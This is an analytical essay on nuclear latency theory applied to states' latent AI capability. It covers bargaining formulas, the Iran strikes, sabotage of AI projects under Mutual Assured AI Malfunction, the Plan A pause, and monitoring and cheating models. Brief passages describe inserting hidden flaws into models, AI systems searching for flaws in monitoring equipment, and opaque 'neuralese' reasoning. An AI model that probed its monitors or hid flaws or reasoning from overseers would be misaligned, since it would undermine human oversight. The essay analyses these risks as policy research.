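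In March 1977, the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant but no bomb. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, uses the speech to introduce three ways such a country can pressure others. It can threaten to acquire the bomb, which its rivals would dislike even if it never used one. It can threaten to build a bomb during a war and then use it. Or it can get so close to having a bomb that an attacker can't rule out that it already has one. The American commander had this worry about Iraq before the ground war of 1991.

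Delay weakens these threats. An attacker may expect to win the war or destroy the plants before the bomb is ready, and its leaders may not care much about consequences their successors will face. Building a bomb is also expensive and can bring sanctions, so a rival won't believe that a country would do it over a minor dispute. Fuhrmann concludes that latency can deter only if other countries know about the enrichment or reprocessing plant and the dispute involves the latent country's vital interests. If the threat is simply to acquire the bomb, the country also has to convince its rivals that it won't do so if they leave it alone.

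Statistical studies disagree on whether nuclear latency helps a state deter or bargain with others. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) published a dataset covering 1939 to 2012 that identifies 31 countries that had developed the capacity to build a bomb. They found preliminary evidence that other states were less likely to start military disputes with these countries. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, examined a variety of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

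Fuhrmann then collected better data for *Influence Without Arms* (2024), which draws on a list of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries, from laboratories to commercial plants. In one test, he measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. He looked at how this changed after one of the two became able to enrich or reprocess, and compared it with the change in comparable pairs over the same period. He also separated countries that were racing for a bomb from those that were not.

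When the newly latent country was showing restraint, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar, and the effect lasted at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, their positions became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. In Fuhrmann's other tests, restrained countries went through fewer international crises and their rivals were less likely to build bombs of their own. Countries that raced ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

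This could explain why the earlier studies disagreed, because a sample that mixes racing and restrained countries might show a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on the mixture. But the voting test is not strong evidence that latency wins concessions. A government that decides against racing for a bomb may also be improving relations with its rivals in other ways, and a rival usually gives up very little by casting a friendlier vote at the UN.

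### Volpe's trade-off

*Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) asks when a weak country can use its ability to build the bomb to extract concessions from a superpower. It examines four cases in detail. During the Berlin crisis, West German officials used Soviet and American fears of a German bomb to support their demands on both superpowers. In the 1960s, Japan tried to gain leverage over the United States by letting suspicions grow about its civil nuclear programme. North Korea issued more open ultimatums in the early 1990s, and in 1994 the United States promised it two power reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil in return for a freeze on plutonium production. Iran turned to diplomacy in 2003, after its secret facilities were exposed, partly to ward off an attack.

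Some countries won concessions this way, but many others got nothing or brought pressure on themselves. Volpe's case studies can't establish a general success rate, because he chose countries that had tried the strategy. They are more useful for explaining why the strategy sometimes fails.

His explanation is that the country has to make both a threat and a promise believable. It threatens to build the bomb if the superpower refuses its demands, and promises not to if the superpower agrees. If the country has too little nuclear capacity, its threat isn't believable, but if it has too much, the superpower suspects that the country will build the bomb whatever happens.

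A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose a superpower would lose *H* if the country built a bomb. It thinks the country will build with probability *t* if it refuses to pay, and with probability *s* if it pays. Refusing costs the superpower *tH* on average. Paying still leaves an expected loss of *sH*, so the most it should pay is

(*t* − *s*) × *H*

With little capacity, *t* might be 10 per cent and *s* 5 per cent, so the promise would be worth 5 per cent of *H*. With moderate capacity, they might be 60 and 20 per cent, making the promise worth 40 per cent of *H*. If the country were almost finished, they might be 95 and 90 per cent, and the promise would again be worth only 5 per cent of *H*. These numbers are invented, but they produce the pattern Volpe describes in the NPS Foundation interview *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, where he compares a country's leverage to an upside-down U. He finds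 that a country's bargaining position is best around the point where it becomes able to produce fissile material.

Fuhrmann is more optimistic than Volpe about countries closer to a bomb. He expects a country to gain influence as the time it needs to build one gets shorter, and thinks a country near that point can still reassure others by obeying the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work on explosives. The two disagree partly because Fuhrmann mostly studies deterrence, which only requires a rival to leave things as they are, while Volpe studies demands for something new, which a rival has more reason to resist.

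### Threatening to build a model

To use this strategy with AI, a country first needs a target that would be worse off if it built an advanced model. Superpowers oppose the spread of nuclear weapons because even a few bombs limit what they can do to a weaker country. A European model somewhat behind the frontier might take customers from American companies, but it would hardly limit the American government. Governments already back such projects, and there is no public sign that anyone has offered them concessions to stop.

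A frontier model might alarm a superpower, particularly if it were very good at cyberattacks or AI research, so its *H* could be large. But a country with 20,000 H100s would need years to train one, so few people would believe the threat, and *t* is small. The models the country could build quickly have a small *H*.

One exception might be a country that could build a near-frontier model and threatened to publish the weights. Criminals everywhere could use the published model, and nobody could withdraw it, so the target might give up a good deal to prevent its release. However, the threatening country's own banks and hospitals would be among the potential victims, and other governments would probably treat the threat as blackmail.

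If a superpower were worried enough to bargain, the country would probably ask for guaranteed access to the superpower's models and chips. Supplying chips would be awkward because the country could use them to break its promise not to build advanced AI. The United States reduced a similar problem with North Korea by offering a type of reactor poorly suited to making bomb material. AI chips have no such convenient substitute, but the superpower could provide access to finished models running in its own data centres and withdraw it if the country cheated.

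The country would also have to make its restraint believable. A country with nuclear technology can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors measure its uranium and plutonium, but AI has no equivalent treaty. A country could let foreign engineers monitor its chips, agree to destroy some of them, or accept a limit on the size of its training runs. All of these conflict to some extent with keeping a team ready to build, since engineers stay in practice by training models. A fixed limit would also become less effective each year, because better algorithms would get more out of the same compute.

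Commercial incentives make the promise even less believable. Unlike atomic bombs, which have no civilian market, a good AI model can earn money and improve public services, so its builders would have reasons to continue after the superpower had paid. If *t* were 30 per cent and *s* 25 per cent, the superpower should pay only 5 per cent of *H*, and *H* itself may be small.

Latent AI capability also wouldn't reliably deter a military attack. In the illustrative timetable, a well-prepared country needs 175 days to build its model, and an attacker could cut the power to its data centres long before then. Uncertainty might be a better deterrent, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer has an unreleased model much more capable than its public ones, and might hesitate to provoke that developer. But a country that encourages this uncertainty makes its promises of restraint harder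 to believe.

### Leverage from a better fallback

A country can also use a latent AI capability to resist other people's demands. This doesn't require it to threaten anyone. If a foreign supplier, or its government, threatens a cut-off that would cost the country *D*, the country should accept any demand that costs it less than *D*. With a fallback that restores a share *q* of the loss, refusing costs only

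(1 − *q*) × *D*

and this becomes the most that the supplier can extract.

In the insurance example, a two-year cut-off causes a loss of €200 billion. Without a fallback, a European government might give in to demands costing up to that amount. A fallback that restored half the value from the first day would lower this limit to €100 billion. If the fallback took six months to build, Europe would bear the full loss during that time and the limit would be €125 billion, so a demand costing Europe €150 billion would still fail.

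This kind of leverage avoids Volpe's trade-off. The supplier doesn't need a promise that the country won't build, so extra capacity doesn't undermine the bargain. A finished model works better here than a latent one because it removes the six-month wait. The supplier only has to believe the fallback would work, which is a good reason to publish the results of a rehearsal.

The formula gives only an upper limit on what a supplier can charge. If several companies compete, the price may already be far below (1 − *q*)*D*, in which case the fallback won't reduce it. A published model is also a fallback of sorts. With the earlier figures of 40 per cent for a published model and 50 per cent for a national reserve, the reserve lowers the limit only from €120 billion to €100 billion, ignoring the time either takes to set up.

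A fallback is also useful only in a dispute where the supplier wants something. The June 2026 order arose from a safety concern, so Europe could not have bargained its way out by showing that it had an alternative. But a publicly known fallback might discourage deliberate coercion, because a cut-off would hurt Europe less and still cost the supplier about as much revenue.

### Iran

A country may want its capacity only for defence, but a rival can't always tell, and may decide to destroy it first. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which states seriously considered attacking an enemy's nuclear plants to prevent it from getting the bomb. Iran is the most important recent case and the clearest example of a country that got very close to a bomb and stopped.

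Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep only a small stockpile. Negotiators designed the limits so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began breaking the limits the following year. By April 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing only about four more atoms. In July 2024, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks, although making a weapon would have taken longer.

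Iranian leaders had expected this sort of capability to protect them. Fuhrmann quotes former president Rafsanjani as saying that once Iran mastered the fuel cycle, "to attack Iran would be foolhardy". Rafsanjani may have been right for a while. Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, argued in December 2024 that Iran's closeness to a weapon had at least partly deterred President Biden and contributed to his opposition to an Israeli strike on its nuclear facilities.

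Six months later, Iran's latency did not protect it from attack. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and another nuclear site at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attack began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel's government claimed that Iran was taking steps towards one.

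The strikes damaged the plants badly, but inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That war had aims well beyond the nuclear programme, so the June 2025 attack is better evidence about the dangers of hedging.

On one reading, hedging provoked the attack. Iran had no convincing civilian use for so much 60 per cent uranium, and the day before Israel struck, the IAEA's board had declared it in breach of its obligations to inspectors. In Volpe's terms, Israel may have thought *s* was so high that another agreement would be worth little. Nobody has attacked Japan, though its plutonium could supply far more bombs than Iran's uranium. Japan accepts thorough inspections and has an American security guarantee.

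The opposite reading is that Iran's mistake was to stop before it had built a nuclear weapon. North Korea carried on until it had them, and the United States has not bombed its plants. Iran suffered the sanctions and sabotage that come with a suspected weapons programme, but had no weapon to deter the final attack.

The comparison with North Korea leaves out the most dangerous step, which is the dash to build a bomb. Israel was watching for that, so an earlier dash might only have brought an earlier attack. North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul long before it had a bomb. By June 2025, attacking Iran had become more urgent, and also easier because Iran had lost much of its equivalent protection. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences the previous October and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate.

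Both readings could therefore be partly right. A state that is close to the bomb but has little ability to reassure its enemies or retaliate by other means might be in more danger than one that is further away or already has the bomb.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that states might attack AI projects for similar reasons is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no superpower would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and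 each state would hold back because it expected this.

An attacker could start by spying, then use insiders or hackers to quietly sabotage training. Training is unpredictable enough that a developer might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary disappointing result. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence would be very difficult. Burying a data centre could make it take three to five times as long to build, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

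If MAIM worked as intended, it would leave the superpowers latent. Each would have many of the means to attempt superintelligence but would not dare to try. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a temporary standoff that should give states time to agree on inspections.

A latent state's safety depends on what its rivals regard as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spare data centres that merely provide AI services to consumers. But they also think a state should expect an attack if *any* rival finds its project unacceptably risky, so it would have to reassure even the most nervous one. If three rivals each had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the project too risky, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one did.

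The timing makes this worse, because chips that serve customers one week can start a training run the next, and a rival that waits for the run may have too little time to stop it. Suppose the run takes 72 days, as in the earlier example, and the rival needs 30 days to notice it and 30 to agree on a response. That leaves 12 days to attack. The rival might prefer to act when it sees preparations, such as a government taking chips back from other users or rehearsing a large run, but both are routine in a well-run latent programme.

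Most latent countries are probably too small to provoke an attack. A reserve of 20,000 H100s would need decades to produce a model that matches a future frontier model, so it is not a plausible bid for world domination. The danger is greater for the United States or China, or for a coalition with hundreds of thousands of chips, because their preparations could be the start of such a bid.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

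There are good reasons to doubt that states would behave as MAIM describes. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the debate using the example of an American project that China might attack. Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay the project by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

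The objection to MAIM most relevant to latency is that it has no clear line for a state to cross. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that China never had an obvious moment to attack. Defenders of MAIM reply that a vague line can still deter. NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft must do before a member will shoot it down, yet Russia is presumably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. An attacker could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show the other side where the line was before anyone used missiles.

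That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a deterrent, but it does little to reassure a state that wants to remain latent. A vague line deters states that only want to keep the option of building advanced AI, as well as those trying to build it. A state that is holding back may not learn it has crossed the line until someone damages its data centre.

Another objection is that China would be afraid to attack. An attack on American soil could lead to nuclear war, and physical strikes on a rival's civilian data centres are far outside what states now consider normal. Cyberattacks are already common and would be less dangerous, but they might not cause a six-month delay. MAIM's defenders answer that ideas about strategy can change quickly once leaders see a new threat, and that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

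The United States might also move its chips underground or spread training across many sites so that it could continue despite attacks. This would be slow and expensive, because its compute is now concentrated in places an enemy can find. China could also make the United States reluctant to trust American models for military work by inserting hidden flaws into them, or just by claiming to have done so.

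China might not need to attack if it could catch up quickly, either by building its own system or by stealing the weights. A superpower with latent capability could therefore be less likely to attack a rival's project, because it would have a safer way to avoid being left behind. Delaney points out that China may have too few chips to compete even if it obtains the same models. In that case, sabotage could still look like its only chance to stop an American lead from becoming permanent.

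## Why a pause leaves both sides able to restart

The United States and China might agree to stop building more advanced AI instead of threatening each other's data centres. Both would then be latent, because each would lack the next model but still have its chips, its staff and the weights of its last permitted model. The step they had yet to take would be clear, since it would be the one the agreement prohibited.

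If chip factories kept running, both sides would also get closer to the next model while they waited. Suppose a developer stops just before a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have taken its 100,000 H100s about 145 days. If its stock of chips doubles every year, then after two years of keeping to the pause it could finish the same run in about 36 days. With a hundred times as many chips, it would need about a day and a half, provided they worked together as efficiently as before, and pre-training would no longer be much of an obstacle.

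### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a pause of this kind, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), lets the number of chips grow enormously. Usually known by its subtitle, Plan A, it is a year-by-year scenario from a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, a co-author, who wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

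Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how this would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would trace nearly all the existing chips and move them to data centres that both could audit. AI companies would keep training and selling models there, up to a capability limit that the governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, once models matched the best human experts, the governments would stop raising the limit. They would use those models over the next few years to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and would start building it around 2040. If the problem were still unsolved then, the pause could continue indefinitely, according to the interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

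Companies would have to publish how they train their models, and regulators would ban the methods they considered too dangerous. Most of the progress would therefore come from extra chips. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, quotes Plan A's projections that the world's stock of compute will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. Plan A calls this a slowdown, but projects that the economy will roughly double every year while it lasts.

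### How quickly a cheat could catch up

An agreement like this can hold only if each side has time to respond when the other secretly resumes development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much time that is. Gan, an economist, models a leader and a follower. The follower improves its AI partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If both have paused and the follower secretly starts again, it reaches the leader's level after

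*T*\* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. Here *G* is the gap in capability when the follower restarts, *a* is the progress its own research makes each month, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower's own research adds 3.4 points while diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap. The follower starts by gaining 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months at a constant pace. But it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer, so halfway there it gains only about 10 points a month. The formula gives 12 months to close the whole gap.

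This version treats the follower's research speed as fixed, but in a pause like Plan A the follower keeps getting more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so the follower's research speed doubles each year. In the illustration, one doubling cuts the wait to about 8 months and a second cuts it to about 5. Gan's fuller model, in which the follower also speeds up during the dash itself, gives a wait of 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The capability gap stays the same throughout, so an inspector who only compared the two countries' best models would not detect that the wait had shortened.

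The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the honest side needs to restart its own programme. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, because by then the follower could overtake the leader before the inspectors found anything.

The model starts from the AI Futures Project's proposed lead of four to eight months and catch-up time of about a year. Both figures are judgements, and Gan calculates the importance of diffusion from them instead of measuring it. The claim that the window shrinks is more secure than the estimate of its exact length, because it follows from more chips making research faster.

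### What each side would pay to prevent it

Closer monitoring makes cheating riskier but costs more. Gan therefore asks whether any level of monitoring is both strict enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept.

Let *C* be what a country gets if both pause, *R* what it gets if both race, and *B* what it gets from a secret advance that the other side discovers too late. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts too, and the cheat gets only *R*. Inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the chance that they miss it for a whole window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

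*m* ≥ (1/*w*) × ln[(*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

Monitoring at that rate costs each country *k* × *m*. Neither will pay more than it gains from cooperating, so the agreement also requires

*k* × *m* ≤ *C* − *R*

In Gan's example, *C* is 2.5, *R* is 1.0, *B* is 3.2 and *k* is 27. Each country therefore gains 1.5 from cooperating and will spend up to that much on monitoring. The table shows what each country would have to spend if it could restart its own programme instantly.

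| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for adequate monitoring. They might race before then too, because each has good reason to race if it expects the other to, so the calculation shows only when a deal could hold.

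Deterring cheating takes much less monitoring than stopping it. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a secret advance still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. The 32 per cent chance of failure makes cheating no better than cooperating on average, but that wouldn't reassure a government much if it thinks one successful breakout could destroy it. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the deal. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed about half the time.

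The payoffs are also based on assumptions. Gan calculated them from values for surviving and for controlling the technology, and from chances of catastrophe of 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of the two values. Month 18.9 therefore illustrates how the model's parts fit together and is not a sound basis for planning a treaty.

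### How the date moves

Halving the cost of monitoring would let cooperation last until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause in the example. By then, too little of the pause would remain for a side that cheated to catch up. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the first day. If slow bureaucracy meant the honest side needed two months to restart, cooperation would last only until month 10.9.

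Countries can also make the agreement more valuable by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and having inspectors verify it. Gan's simulations suggest this would cut the risk under a mutual pause by about a third. Applying that to the example lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

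The AI Futures Project expects monitoring to improve as AI does. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes the project's claim that reliable lie detection would make international agreements more stable than ever, since a government that refused the test would need an excuse. In Gan's terms, that would reduce *k*. The commentary points out that the monitoring tools will be fairly weak when the deal has to start. Monitoring would have to improve faster than the window shrank.

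Plan A might also make its pause harder to sustain by having companies share their research and letting other countries catch up, which is partly meant to prevent any government or firm from having a monopoly. Gan finds that the window is shorter between similar rivals. A follower six months behind but with the same compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, too quickly for the agreement in the example ever to work. If the countries were also equal in capability, a country that cheated would immediately take the lead, so the deal could hold only if a small lead was harmless. Cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a country needed a 12-month lead to dominate the other, but it could never begin if a six-month lead were enough.

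Plan A's compute grows much more slowly during the planned pause of 2035 to 2040 than Gan assumes. At the middle of the projected range, it would double about every 18 months instead of every six. With the simple formula and the figures from the earlier illustration, the window would take about 50 months to fall to the critical 6.89, compared with about 17 at Gan's rate. That is much closer to the five years Plan A aims for, although the estimate ignores how similar the two countries would have become by then.

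The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the model's own simulations, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating. Monitoring can't deter a rival that expects no response, so an agreement is hardest to enforce when the leader most fears a race, even though that fear is also the best reason to want one. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough for the threat to work, but the cost of monitoring ends cooperation at month 10.4.

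In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI better than any human expert. A secret advance is therefore worth making only if the follower can do something decisive with its temporary lead. A model that could disable the leader's computer networks might be enough, but one slightly better at research probably wouldn't be.

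### The chance of a breakdown

The plan doesn't assume that the deal will last. One of its authors estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that an international slowdown will break down or degrade badly within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7 per cent a year, and 29 per cent over a five-year pause.

The record of arms control somewhat supports this pessimism. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear weapons for decades before relations between Russia and the United States broke down over Ukraine and the last treaty expired in 2026. The Iran deal was much shorter-lived. These are only a few cases, and none required countries to hold back something as profitable as AI, but AI's profitability probably makes an agreement less stable.

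Astral Codex Ten therefore argues that governments should aim to get what they want from a pause within a decade or two. A longer pause might give researchers more time, but politicians would have more chances to abandon it. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even if they did.

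### Dry tinder

A failed deal could be more dangerous than no deal. Kokotajlo says countries that had stopped on the brink of automating AI research might resume with ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had. Forethought calls this build-up "dry tinder". It would fuel an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve each other at an accelerating rate.

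Forethought uses the plan's projections to estimate how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal collapsed. The plan projects that compute will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5²) faster than in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be roughly 600 times (5⁴) faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

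These numbers depend heavily on the fivefold estimate. If research speed doubles when compute quadruples, as Gan assumes, a tenfold increase in compute makes research only about 3.2 times faster. A race resumed in 2033 would then be 10 times faster, shrinking the year to five weeks, and one resumed in 2040 would be 100 times faster, shrinking it to four days. Under either estimate, governments would have very little time to intervene.

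Training methods would pile up along with chips. Companies would have published many that regulators had then banned, and a country that broke the agreement could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion. Any one of them might get superintelligence within a week of starting in secret, so the others would be tempted to start first.

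Whether this is a good reason to reject Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make matters much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a sudden explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, the build-up could create the danger the agreement was meant to avoid.

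### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's remedy is to make the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would also need a regular encrypted message from the rival country to keep working. If either side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy its rival's data centres. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

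Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", safe from the other side. These reserves would fix in advance how much latent capability everyone had left if the deal broke down. Forethought reports that the United States would hold 80 per cent of the reserved chips, China 8 per cent and the rest of the world 12 per cent, in line with their shares before the deal. By 2040, the United States would have only 35 per cent of the compute in use, China 20 per cent and the rest of the world 45 per cent. If the destruction went as planned, the race would resume with far fewer chips, and the United States would regain most of its original advantage.

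Forethought doubts that anyone would notice a violation soon enough. If an intelligence explosion takes a few days, investigating a suspected violation might take just as long. The side that cheated could also copy its new model's weights and research to somewhere safe just before it lost its data centres, which would give it a decisive head start in rebuilding. And it could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to look for such flaws, but acknowledges that the people who maintain the equipment have to look for them too.

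The rival would then have to destroy the data centres quickly. A country that had prepared well to cheat could disable the shutdown system on its chips and fly in troops to defend the buildings. Keeping the cheating country's armed forces out of the region would help. A third power would be harder to deal with, because if Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could decide to cheat together.

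Forethought worries most about whether a government would choose to carry out the threat. If the United States cheats, China can either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and race. Destroying the data centres would be ruinously expensive and wouldn't make China more likely to win, since the United States would already be ahead and could have saved its model. It would also leave China with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half. China would carry out the threat only if it feared the AI itself enough to prefer this outcome to racing.

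The destruction would have to extend well beyond data centres. A cheat with its chip factories intact could soon replace what it had lost, and one with billions of robots could build new factories. The factories and robots would both have to be destroyed, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against blowing up most of the economy would be far greater. A president who had inherited the agreement from a predecessor might well hesitate for a few days, which could be too long.

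One possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems make the decision and bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation but make false alarms much more dangerous. Radar can detect a missile launch, but an intelligence explosion has no equally obvious sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, compares detecting one to relying on a panel of quarrelsome experts to decide whether missiles have been launched. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that deliberately vulnerable data centres might tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them, or to strike before it lost its own data centres.

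A country might also use the system for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines China destroying everyone's compute because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. It also criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle disagreements before they reach that point, apart from the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. One of the plan's authors replied that they had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better design, but thought that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to work out the rest as they went. That may be true in a world already racing towards superintelligence, but a finance minister would still want to know what kind of dispute could wreck the country's economy.

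### Freezing hardware instead

Governments could avoid building up most of the unused potential for rapid AI progress by freezing the number of chips and letting better software slowly improve AI. Forethought leans towards starting this way but isn't sure which approach is safer.

The argument for adding chips is that they let developers use safer methods. Many current models work through problems in written language, which people can read and check. A more efficient model might reason in internal numbers that nobody can interpret ("neuralese"). With plenty of compute, developers could avoid neuralese and make up for the lost efficiency by running larger models. Kokotajlo compares this kind of loss of efficiency to the price of seat belts and airbags, and doubts that anyone could build a safe superintelligence at full speed without accepting such losses. Extra compute would also let developers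 run more AI researchers to work on safety during the pause. On this view, a pause that didn't advance AI or put it to work would achieve much less.

Chips are also easier to guard than ideas. A better algorithm could leak to a covert project and make its few hidden chips more productive, while an extra data centre in Mongolia would not help it. Forethought suggests reducing leaks through better security and by favouring algorithms that only work well on a large scale or on the legitimate projects' own hardware, but nobody has shown that developers could rely on either method.

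Forethought's main argument for freezing chips first is that governments could change their minds later. As in real-options theory, the choice that is easier to reverse should come first. If governments froze chips and then found that they couldn't make neuralese safe, they could still build more data centres, although this would take time. But if they built the data centres first and then found that they couldn't detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy very valuable property, and the owners would resist.

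Software progress isn't completely reversible either, because a government can't make researchers forget an algorithm, even though it can destroy a data centre. If the freeze encouraged researchers to find much more efficient methods, every existing chip would become more dangerous, including any that inspectors had missed. A hardware freeze is probably easier to reverse than Plan A, but by less than Forethought's comparison suggests.

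Some people would go further and reduce the latent capability itself. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposes heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, which would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it and might gain 15 to 30 years. Another wants governments to destroy a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, and to disperse the teams that know how to build them. If the agreement failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train a leading model, which would leave time to negotiate another.

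This would change a pause more than any amount of monitoring, because a broken promise would no longer lead to superintelligence within days. One of the plan's authors replied that it might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly that a country could secretly keep 100,000 chips. In Plan A, they would give the country little advantage because legitimate projects have vastly more compute. In a world without advanced chips, they might be enough to overtake everyone else. The reader answered that most chips fail after about five years, so the country would also need a secret source of new ones.

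## What inspectors can and cannot verify

Inspectors examining a foreign AI programme may want to know what equipment exists, what it is being used for, how soon it could be put to another use, and what its owner intends. They can determine fairly well what equipment exists, but they can learn almost nothing about the owner's intentions.

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre where 20,000 H100s run a public chatbot. They can count the chips and record the serial numbers, but they need measuring instruments or access to the software to confirm that the chips are answering customers' questions. To estimate how soon the chips could train a new model, they would also have to know what data, code and partly trained weights the owner has stored, perhaps in another building. Even if they found all of it, they wouldn't know whether the owner planned to use it.

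The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. That definition suits a ban on training, which is an action, but latency is a capacity that inspectors can only estimate from what they find. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. The IAEA can conclude that all of Japan's plutonium is in peaceful use, yet specialists still disagree about whether Japan is deliberately keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons.

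### Detection and disclosure

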